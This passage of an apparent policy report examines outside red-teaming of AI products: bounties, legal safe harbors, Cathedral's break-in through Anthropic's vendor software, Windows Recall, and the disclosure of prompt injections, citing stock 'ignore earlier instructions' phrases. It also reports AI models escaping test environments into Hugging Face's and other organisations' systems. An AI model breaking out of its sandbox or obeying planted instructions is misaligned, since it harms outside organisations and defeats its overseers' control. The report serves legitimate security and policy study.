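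Google's figures suggest that concentrated effort can find many more flaws. Between 2023 and October 2025, Google paid over $430,000 for reports of AI flaws. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says that an invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If the first total includes the event, the open program had paid very little in two years. But the invited experts may have had better access or support, or may have saved their findings for the event.

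Bug bounty programs cover jailbreaks the least. Few people think a company should pay for a prompt that makes a chatbot swear, and the contests pay well for the biological jailbreaks that matter most. But the contests are open only to people with relevant experience, and their nondisclosure agreements make it hard for outsiders to learn what participants found. Someone who discovers a universal jailbreak outside a contest can report it to Anthropic by email, but the company's public bounty rules don't commit it to paying.

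## Legal protection for outside testers, 2022 to 2026

Someone who looks for a jailbreak is probably breaking the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney, among others, prohibited jailbreaks and other ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. The companies wrote these terms to deter misuse, but the terms apply equally to researchers who intend to report what they find.

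### What a tester risks

The most immediate risk is losing an account. A company can close one without going to court, and many terms of service let it do so without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the most at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so nobody else can check the number of suspensions or their causes.

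The paper describes one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors, who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarized existing pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. The lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

Researchers can often keep a copy of the ordinary software they study, but ChatGPT and Claude run on their makers' servers, so a researcher without an account can't study them. Much of the early research used Meta's Llama models, partly because anyone could download them and test them in private.

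A lawsuit is a more serious threat. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US law, allows criminal charges and civil suits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Lawyers have not settled how it applies to attacks on AI models. A tester who sends a malicious email to their own mail assistant has permission to use the assistant, though not in that way. Trying the same email on a stranger's mailbox is much harder to defend, because the tester is reading someone else's data without permission.

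Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which include software. A company might argue that a model's safeguards are such measures. Deliberate violations for profit can be crimes.

In February 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss claims in The New York Times's copyright suit and alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence. OpenAI thereby showed it was willing to describe adversarial testing of its model as hacking, though it was defending itself against a large company, not suing a researcher.

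Longpre and colleagues argue that these risks also affect what people study. A cautious researcher may test whether a chatbot writes something rude and avoid the more dangerous question of what an agent can do with its tools. The evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do such research. They stood to benefit from better protection, but the sample also leaves out anyone the risks had deterred completely.

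### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

On May 19, 2022, the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the results mainly to make such systems safer. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explains that prosecutors will also decline most cases in which the person only exceeded what a contract allowed. A tester who only breaks a chatbot's terms of service is therefore unlikely to face federal charges under the CFAA.

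The policy binds only federal prosecutors. A company can still sue under the same law, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that some state anti-hacking laws are even broader than the federal one.

The definition also depends on the words "security flaw". An injection that steals a user's email fits easily, but it is less clear that the words cover a jailbreak, or a test of whether a model treats job applicants of different races equally. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department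 for guidance on AI. The public bounty rules described earlier draw a similar line, so testers whose work doesn't qualify for a bounty often also lack a clear promise from prosecutors not to charge them.

### The refused copyright exemption

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from section 1201. Security researchers already had an exemption when a 2023 petition asked for one that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these requests, supported an exemption for AI research modeled on the one for security.

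The Copyright Office refused the proposed DMCA exemption for AI security research in October 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, accepted that the trustworthiness of AI systems was important but found that the harms the researchers described came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office stressed that the decision did not judge the research itself.

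Perlmutter's reasoning fits the cases researchers complained about most. Midjourney did not need copyright law to suspend Southen, and an exemption from section 1201 would not have restored the account. But Perlmutter did not rule out section 1201 applying to a jailbreak, so researchers still faced the legal doubt that had led them to seek an exemption. Four months earlier, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) had taken the matter to Congress in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, complaining that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had done nothing similar for research on AI safety.

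### A legal and a technical safe harbor

If the main obstacle is the companies' control of their own platforms, the companies can remove much of it themselves. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which a company promises researchers who follow its disclosure policy that it will:

- make no claim against them under the DMCA for getting around technical protections;
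- treat their research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws;
- waive any terms of use that would forbid the research, for that purpose only;
- make it known that they acted in good faith if somebody else takes them to court.

The second commitment is a technical safe harbor, which protects researchers' accounts. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, and would offer a transparent appeals process to reinstate anyone it suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. Both commitments would cover research on any behavior that the company's usage policy forbids, so they would protect work on jailbreaks and biased answers as well as on stolen data.

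In return, researchers would have to test only systems within the stated scope, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not be allowed to open other people's data deliberately, and if a flaw exposed it anyway, they would have to stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

The proposal's most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" on this. A researcher has to decide whether to run a test before knowing the result, while the company decides whether to honor its promise after seeing it. If the result is embarrassing, the company has a reason to fault the researcher's methods. Under the proposal, protection would depend on whether the researcher could justify their conduct in court.

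Longpre and colleagues address the objection that criminals would call themselves researchers. They reply that the protection depends on what people do, and that someone who sells stolen data has not followed a disclosure policy. This test works well for the legal safe harbor because a court can look at the whole record afterwards.

Protecting researchers' accounts is harder, because a company that sees a user repeatedly asking for instructions to make a nerve agent has to decide immediately whether to cut the user off, and a researcher's prompts may look exactly like a terrorist's. The paper offers two solutions. Universities or nonprofit groups could approve researchers in advance and give them access keys that the company can trace, with each organization answering for misuse by its own people. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social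 media data. Alternatively, the company could suspend first and let the researcher appeal under published criteria and deadlines.

Approval in advance suits a planned academic study, but it would have been little help to someone like Rehberger, who tested Kiro on the day Amazon released it. A fast appeal is probably more useful to independent testers, and it doesn't let a company choose a few friendly partners and ignore its critics.

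Neither safe harbor can protect anyone from criminal law. In some places it is illegal to generate certain images for any reason, and a company can't waive such a law.

### Company policies since 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared seven AI companies and found that only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their usage policies. OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process. The safe harbors that existed mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts.

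OpenAI was a partial exception. After reading an early draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, although the authors thought the scope was still unclear. Their account is the only evidence that the draft prompted the change, but it is specific, and OpenAI added the categories the draft had requested. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

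Anthropic kept the clause that the proposal criticized most. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, updated in February 2025, the company promises not to take legal action against anyone who "in our sole determination" made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Its bounty rules of May 2026 use the same words. Both documents add that Anthropic will generally presume good faith if a researcher follows its guidelines. Neither document declares the research authorized under the CFAA, waives the terms of use or mentions the researcher's account.

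Anthropic's 2025 policy also excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". In it, Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email but does not clearly promise to protect those who search for them.

Publishing can also put a researcher's protection at risk. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but it asks them to wait for written confirmation. Neither document sets a deadline for that confirmation, although the bounty rules also refer researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. A researcher who publishes because the company has stopped answering could lose the presumption of good faith.

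GitHub's bounty terms, by comparison, treat research that follows its policy as authorized under the CFAA and the DMCA. GitHub also promises not to report accidental or good-faith violations to the police, and it grants a limited exemption from its site policies. Its lawyers evidently considered these commitments an acceptable risk for a large software company.

### HackerOne's terms for AI research

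On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI research, which companies on its platform can adopt. It supplements the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which HackerOne introduced in 2022 for ordinary security research. The new terms cover tests of how a model behaves, including attempts to get around its safeguards.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the company's guide to both sets of terms, lists academic work among the recommendations it follows. This includes Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre's memo to Congress and *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on how outsiders should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. The proposals for a safe harbor had thus reached a company that could present them to hundreds of AI developers and their customers.

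The guide sets three standards for a good safe harbor:

1. Protection applies to good-faith research from the start, without waiting for the researcher to accept terms when submitting a report.
2. The company does not decide alone what counts as good faith. If it and the researcher disagree, they look to common best practices.
3. The company cannot withdraw protection later because of a disagreement.

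HackerOne does not say who settles a dispute when each side claims that best practice supports it. The second standard is still better than a clause that lets the company decide alone.

| | Proposal by Longpre and colleagues | HackerOne's AI terms | Anthropic's bounty rules, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research counts as authorized | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Exemption from terms of use | Yes, for the research only | Limited | Not stated |
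| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Both sides, using common standards | Anthropic |
| Research on jailbreaks | Covered | Covered | Out of scope |
| Suspended accounts | Appeal and reinstatement | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Claims by other parties | Company confirms good faith | Company supports the researcher | Not mentioned |

HackerOne adopted most of the 2024 proposal's legal protections but none of its technical ones. A company could therefore follow all of HackerOne's terms and still suspend a researcher's account through an automatic filter.

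It is unclear which AI companies have accepted the terms. HackerOne's announcement does not name any companies that have adopted them, and mentions Anthropic only as a customer. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 rules has a field for each of the two safe harbors, and both are empty. Anthropic may not have adopted either one, or the fields may simply not have been filled in. Anthropic's "sole determination" clause conflicts with HackerOne's second standard.

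Adoption of HackerOne's older terms, the Gold Standard safe harbor, gives some idea of how widely companies may adopt the AI version. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), published by the maker of an automated testing tool, found that 171 of the 590 programs visible to a researcher's account on May 6, 2026 (29%) had the Gold Standard. HackerOne now turns that safe harbor on by default for new programs, but companies have to choose the AI version themselves, so its adoption may well be slower.

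### A shared reporting form

A safe harbor sets out what researchers may do, but they still have to work out where to report what they find. One jailbreak may work on models from several companies, each with its own reporting form and publication rules. In their 2026 paper on FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only 3 let people report anonymously, 9 allowed public disclosure, and 8 coordinated with other organizations. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, had 53.

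FLARE-AI is an open-source form with six required fields. Researchers state early on what kind of problem they have found, and the form then shows only the questions that apply. They can download the finished report and handle it privately, or have FLARE-AI send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. The form accepts anonymous reports, which matters to anyone who fears a lawsuit or a ban. It also includes guidance for material that is illegal to possess, such as child abuse images, where sending the evidence could be a crime. Only one of the 12 existing systems included such guidance.

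The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations in the summer of 2025, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face and MITRE among its collaborators. According to the paper, the recipients shown in its diagram of the form have made real commitments to receive reports. That is more adoption than HackerOne has shown for its AI terms, but agreeing to receive a report is a much smaller commitment than agreeing not to sue. FLARE-AI includes no promises on the recipients' behalf, and a named researcher who uses the form to send one report to eight organizations could face legal action from each of them.

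### Invited and uninvited testers

Governments have paid more attention to testing that companies arrange than to independent testing. Longpre and colleagues cite the EU AI Act, which requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to describe their adversarial testing, whether staff or outsiders carry it out. Article 73 of the act covers the reporting of serious incidents. Canada's voluntary code commits developers to third-party audits before release. These provisions put duties on companies, which can meet a testing duty by hiring an auditor under contract. None of them authorizes independent testers to attack a released product or stops the company from closing their accounts.

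Companies also choose many of their own testers. CyberScoop describes OpenAI's network of outside experts, who apply to join and work on tests that OpenAI commissions, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. They have permission and better access, so they may find problems that uninvited testers would miss. But OpenAI selects them and decides what they examine, and most of the demonstrations since 2022 came from people no company had asked.

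### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

In October 2026 the startup Cathedral used Anthropic's bug bounty to enter Anthropic's business systems. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body, founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to the US government and to companies. The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report and published the story on October 26. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarizes the Post's article. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网科技, 2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, includes more of the article's details.

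Cathedral's AI agents broke in through ordinary office software, without hijacking an AI product. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Cathedral then turned to other companies' commercial tools that Anthropic used for administration and sales. Cathedral said its agents needed less than 12 hours to find a way in. Both statements can be true if Cathedral did not count the failed attempts.

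The agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, and to business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or conversations with Claude.

According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off the access the same day. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed a fix. It also told federal officials and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

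Anthropic said Cathedral had not fully followed the rules, had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems, and had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, as good research practice requires. It had reported the flaws through Anthropic's program earlier in October and had told the vendors, whose names it withheld for security reasons.

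Cathedral and Anthropic both had reasons to present the case as they did. Cathedral had raised $160 million to sell protection against this kind of attack, and one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had an interest in making the intrusion look small. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of Cognition, the maker of Devin, reviewed the report at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside vendors better, but he called the problem difficult and said many companies share it.

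Stamos's view supports Cathedral on the importance of the flaw, but doesn't address whether it obeyed the rules. Under Anthropic's bounty rules, researchers are to exploit a flaw no further than necessary to prove it, avoid opening stored communications, and report any data they access by accident. One Slack message might be enough to prove that a route to Slack exists. Neither company has disclosed how many messages or salary records the agents opened, so outsiders can't tell whether Cathedral went further than necessary. Under the rules, however, Anthropic makes that judgment. Neither Yildirim nor 凤凰网科技 reports any threat of legal action.

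Another condition is easier to apply but unreasonable. To earn the presumption of good faith, a researcher must test for the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting a flaw. People familiar with Cathedral's plans said it wanted to draw attention to the security problems of leading US AI developers. Cathedral may therefore have failed this condition, but so would Brave, Zenity and most other security companies, which publish their findings partly to attract customers. Anthropic could use the condition to refuse protection to the testers it likes least.

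### Why one company's promise was not enough

Even a perfect safe harbor from Anthropic would have left Cathedral legally exposed. Suppose Anthropic uses a sales tool that a vendor runs on its own servers. Anthropic can let a tester look at Anthropic's records in the tool, but it can't authorize the tester to break the vendor's software, because the computers belong to the vendor, and it can't waive the vendor's right to sue. If the flaw also exposes other customers' records, those customers haven't consented either.

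Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy explicitly excludes systems that a service provider or contractor owns, operates or controls, even those under an Anthropic web address. For these systems, researchers must follow the provider's own disclosure rules. The bounty rules are less clear. They refer to "Anthropic's systems" without expressly excluding anyone else's, and Anthropic may pay $100 for flaws that other companies fix in coordination with it. Someone who read only the bounty rules could reasonably think that Anthropic wanted reports of flaws in its suppliers' software. It probably did, but offering to pay for those reports did not in itself authorize attacks on the suppliers' systems.

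HackerOne's AI terms also apply only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The word "controls" leaves some room for argument in comparable cases involving business software. If Anthropic had set a vendor's tool to share files too widely, the mistake would have been in settings that Anthropic controlled. But Anthropic waited for the vendors to confirm repairs before it turned the software back on, which suggests that the flaws Cathedral used were in the vendors' products.

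Anthropic accepts the same restriction when it looks for flaws itself. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to closed-source software only where Anthropic has obtained appropriate authorization. Cathedral could have asked the vendors for permission before attacking their tools, or used their bounty programs if they had any. That would have taken longer, and a vendor could have refused, whereas a criminal would have attacked without permission.

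AI companies could speed up lawful testing by providing for it in their contracts with vendors. An AI company that buys a sales tool could require the vendor to allow good-faith tests of the connection between their systems and to promise not to sue over them. Anthropic would have more bargaining power than any independent researcher, and the vendor's promise would cover the vendor's own software.

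## Whether public demonstrations change release decisions

Legal protection and bounties affect how many outsiders test AI products. Whether their demonstrations change what companies release is a separate question. One of the clearest cases of a company holding back a product doesn't involve an agent.

### Windows Recall

On May 20, 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for its new Copilot+ PCs. Recall took a picture of the screen every few seconds so users could search for anything they had seen. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) compares the feature to a private "photographic memory" and stresses that the pictures never leave the computer. Microsoft planned to release Recall on June 18, turned on by default.

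Storing Recall's screenshots on the user's computer protects them from a break-in at Microsoft, but not from a malicious program on the same computer. Before Recall's release, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont got it running on a PC without the special chip it was supposed to require. His article *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* explained that Recall extracted the text from each screenshot and saved it in an ordinary database file. The file was in the user's own folder, where any program the user ran could read it. Disk encryption did not prevent this, because Windows unlocks the disk when the user signs in.

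Criminals already use programs called infostealers to collect passwords from infected computers. Beaumont ran a widely available one on his test machine. Microsoft's security software detected it, but too late to save the Recall data, according to a passage that Willison (2024) quoted. Microsoft had told BBC News that an attacker would need to be physically at the PC. Beaumont called this untrue and, in a post that Michael Tsai reproduced on his blog, said he had automated the theft.

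In early June, Alexander Hagenah, another security researcher, released TotalRecall, a free program that copied and searched Recall's database and screenshots. Anyone with a test copy of Recall could now check Beaumont's finding.

On June 7 Microsoft announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to sign in with Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN, before Recall would decrypt the pictures or let them search their history. Microsoft also said it had encrypted the search database. On June 13 it postponed the general release and limited the preview to volunteer testers. The new PCs went on sale without what Windows Central's *Microsoft postpones Windows Recall after major backlash* called their headlining feature.

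Microsoft attributed the changes to customer feedback and did not name a researcher. It was also under pressure from governments. Britain's privacy regulator had started asking questions within days of the announcement, and on the day of the delay Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to a US House committee about the company's security failures. These pressures could explain why Microsoft made Recall optional, but they explain the encrypted database much less well, because encryption addressed the specific theft that Beaumont and Hagenah had demonstrated. *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* also links the changes to the researchers' findings. Microsoft announced the changes less than two weeks before the planned release, so the researchers' work very probably changed what it would have shipped.

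Microsoft could retreat more easily because Recall had not yet been released, so no customer lost a feature they relied on. For the same reason, the case falls just outside this report's definition of a public demonstration.

### What Microsoft could rebuild

In September 2024 Microsoft described a new design for Recall. It would process screenshots in an area of memory isolated from the rest of Windows, and a security chip would protect the encryption keys. Users would also be able to remove Recall completely. Testers received this version in November, and Microsoft released it to the public in April 2025.

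Microsoft could redesign Recall because the flaw lay in where it stored its data and which programs could read it. Engineers can change both, and an outsider can check the result by running a program like TotalRecall again. Nobody has a comparable redesign for a model that follows instructions injected through an email.

One part of the new Recall did depend on software recognizing content correctly. This filter was meant to leave sensitive information out of the pictures. When Tom's Hardware tested the preview in December 2024, the filter worked on the payment pages of two online shops but missed a credit card number typed into Notepad. Like the filters that look for injected instructions, it had to recognize something that can appear in too many forms to list.

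Some developers blocked Recall themselves instead of waiting for a better filter. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall's screenshots of its window by default (Schneier, 2025, *Signal Blocks Windows Recall*). Signal used a Windows function meant to stop people from copying protected films, because Microsoft had not given app makers a dedicated way to opt out.

### When a company's own models cause the incident

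OpenAI interrupted its work in August and September 2026, both times after incidents involving its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives two main reasons for the first interruption. In July, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework.

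OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it published the statement, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many jobs involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. It described the effect on research as "great cost and delays".

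In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In response, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then overhauled its security and had resumed training by October 24.

After reading about the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21, Anthropic began on July 23 to look for similar behavior in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organizations. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on the outside firms that build test environments.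 In August, while gathering records for an independent evaluator, it found a fourth incident in a set of runs that its automated search had missed.

Anthropic said it began the review in response to OpenAI's incident. That is stronger evidence of influence than exists for most of the demonstrations since 2022, and it shows that a published account can lead a company to examine its own systems. But the account came from OpenAI, not an outside researcher, and Anthropic stopped tests without withdrawing any product.

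These measures went much further than most responses to outsiders. OpenAI held up models it wanted to sell, but it left Zenity's attacks on Atlas unpatched for months. Severity explains part of the difference, because the models had entered other companies' systems, while outside researchers mostly attack their own test accounts. A company also has the full record of its own incident, so it can't close the report on the grounds that it couldn't reproduce the problem, as GitHub first did with Comment and Control.

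Both companies had commercial reasons to show that they were in control. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that each was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at more than $1 trillion. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan he was encouraged that Anthropic had reviewed its records and published quickly, but concerned that nobody seemed to have been monitoring the tests as they ran.

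### Does disclosure speed up patches?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), economists Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang estimated how publishing flaws in ordinary software affects vendors. They combined records from CERT, a US center that passes reports of flaws to vendors, with records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws.

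One study compared how quickly software vendors patched flaws that were public and flaws that were still secret. Publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment for a flaw it had not yet fixed. For example, if a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch rose from 1% to 2.5%, the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and makers of open-source software were faster than others.

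The researchers could not randomly choose which flaws became public, so the public and private flaws may have differed in other ways. In Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), the software analyst Derek Jones used data they had shared, which covered 2001 to 2003. A simple comparison showed the opposite pattern, with public flaws staying unpatched for longer than private ones. Jones suggested that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first.

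He then fitted a statistical model to allow for severity, year and type of vendor, and concluded that private reporting lengthened the wait for a patch by 35% on average, or 63% in a later version. But his published figures for the first version seem to support the opposite conclusion. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner, and the combined coefficient for private reporting is positive. If a positive coefficient meant a longer wait, the same table would imply that severe flaws take longer to patch, which contradicts his explanation. Both versions also fitted the data poorly.

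Jones therefore does not independently support the 2010 result, although he appears to. The original study is still the more careful one, but its estimate depends on how well it accounted for differences between public and private flaws.

The finding applies best to flaws in the ordinary code around a model, such as Claude Code's list of approved commands. Even for these flaws, companies made most of the fixes described in Rehberger's month of posts before he published, so any pressure to make them came from expecting a post.

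The study applies much less well to a model-level flaw, because it treats a flaw as fixed once it is patched. Adam Gavish of Google's security team wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". If a company blocked one published wording within a day, a study like this would record a very fast patch, even though an attacker could get through with another wording the same day.

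It also measured how quickly vendors patched products that customers already had. A company deciding whether to release a browser agent has other choices, such as leaving out the email function or limiting access to 1,000 users. Faster patches could even encourage earlier releases, as Gal-Or and colleagues predict for companies with bug bounties.

### What companies and researchers stand to gain

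A company that delays releasing an agent may lose customers to a competitor. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI addressed this concern in its safety framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI added that it would still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The policy covers dangerous capabilities, not prompt injection, but the same competition affects agents. A browser that asks for approval before sending each message is slower to use, and customers notice the delay every day, though most will never knowingly encounter an attack.

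Companies sometimes delay or limit a release despite competition. Microsoft sold its new PCs without Recall, and Anthropic began its Chrome extension with a small pilot. Both companies could expect to release their products widely later, so they gave up some time and publicity but not the whole market.

Reputation gives companies a reason to act when the public can understand the danger. It is easy to see why a thief would want a single file containing everything a person has read. Stealing keys from an automated coding job is harder to explain, and most people don't know whether their software depends on such a job. This may be why OpenAI removed the Chat with Code plugin only after an ordinary user's complaint spread online, even though Rehberger had already published a much more serious attack on it.

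Legal liability could make companies care about damage to users, but it is unclear who would be liable. Nolan quotes Eriksen asking who is "ultimately responsible" when an agent causes harm. While this is unsettled, a disclaimer is attractive to companies because it costs almost nothing, doesn't change the features that sell the product, and may help in court by showing that the user knew of the risk.

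Researchers have their own interests in publishing attacks. Bounties for hijacks are often small, so an independent researcher may gain more from a conference talk or a well-known post. Security companies such as Zenity, LayerX and Varonis sell protection against the kinds of attack they publish, and Brave makes a competing browser.

Researchers' interests influence which flaws the public hears about. Researchers have reason to choose famous products and dramatic consequences, give the attack a memorable name, and leave out how often it failed. The publication date can also suit the researcher. Zenity published its attacks on Atlas around the time of the Black Hat conference, months after reporting them to OpenAI. The company had those months to act, but users had no warning about these particular attacks.

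A working exploit is real even if the researcher has a commercial motive. Anyone could run Hagenah's program and see whether it copied the Recall database. The motive is a better reason to doubt claims about how common or new an attack is, especially if the researcher gives no success rate.

### Should every prompt injection be reported privately?

Companies usually ask researchers to report successful prompt injections privately and wait for a fix. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, objects to this practice in an April 2025 essay, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. He argues that prompt injection has no fix. A company can block the reported prompt, but someone will find another, often on the same day, so calling the flaw fixed gives users a false sense of security.

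Bargury regards the risk as a design choice, because an attacker who takes over an agent can do whatever the agent can do for its user. He says customers need to see what can go wrong before they can decide how much power to give an agent, and that companies will not hold back powerful features for safety without public scrutiny.

Bargury would treat prompt injections like malware. When analysts find a new malicious program, they share it as soon as possible instead of reporting it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. They usually share a hash, a short code calculated from the file that lets other people's security software recognize it. Bargury still wants private reports when a company has made a risky mistake in how an agent's parts and permissions fit together.

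Comment and Control supports his concern about false security, because Anthropic's narrow, unannounced fix gave maintainers little reason to ask whether the wider problem remained. Zenity's experience with Atlas supports it less, because OpenAI never claimed to have fixed the attacks and had called prompt injection unsolved the day after the browser launched.

The usual objection to publication is that it helps attackers, and the comparison with malware doesn't answer it. A hash identifies a malicious file without giving anyone a copy, but a hash of a prompt would be nearly useless because changing one word produces a different hash. To warn others effectively, researchers would have to share the prompt's text or describe it closely, and anyone who has the text can use it to attack. Most users of a cloud assistant also have no filter of their own where they could block a new prompt.

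Publication helps attackers only to the extent that they use what researchers publish. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) set out to test how disclosing vulnerabilities in ordinary software affected attackers as well as vendors, since faster patches do less good if publication also brings more attacks.

### What attackers are doing

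On April 23, 2026, Google published a search of the public web for indirect injections. It used Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages each month. The search had three stages:

1. A program looked for typical phrases, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions.
2. Gemini judged what each suspicious passage was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
3. People checked the results.

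The later stages mattered because most of the first matches came from articles and research about prompt injection. Among the rest, Google found pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarize a page, attempts to promote a business, and text meant to keep AI systems away. One site tried to send agents to a page that never finished loading.

A small number of injections were attempts to steal data, and others were commands for an agent to delete all the files on the user's machine. Most looked like experiments or jokes by individual website owners, and Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and inferred that attackers had not yet used that research at scale.

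Several months of published attacks had not led to widespread copying, at least on the open web. This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that criminals copy each attack as soon as it is published.

But the search covered only some of the places where an attacker would plant instructions. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, so Google could not see emails, shared documents or comments on X, where many of the demonstrated attacks started. The list of typical phrases would also have missed an injection written as an ordinary step in a task, like Zenity's newsletter sign-up. A general crawler would have missed instructions visible only to Claude, like those on Ayush Paul's website.

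The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate it would triple in a year, but three months is a short period, and Google gave only the relative increase, which could mean dozens of pages or thousands. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because agents can now do more and criminals can use AI to automate their work. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published more examples from real websites in the same week.

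The evidence supports part of Bargury's proposal. Asking researchers to keep each new attack wording secret until the company blocks it protects users very little, because attackers can write their own. Delaying publication does help when the method of stealing data relies on ordinary code. Rehberger's post on Claude Code, for example, described a method that was already blocked in current versions.

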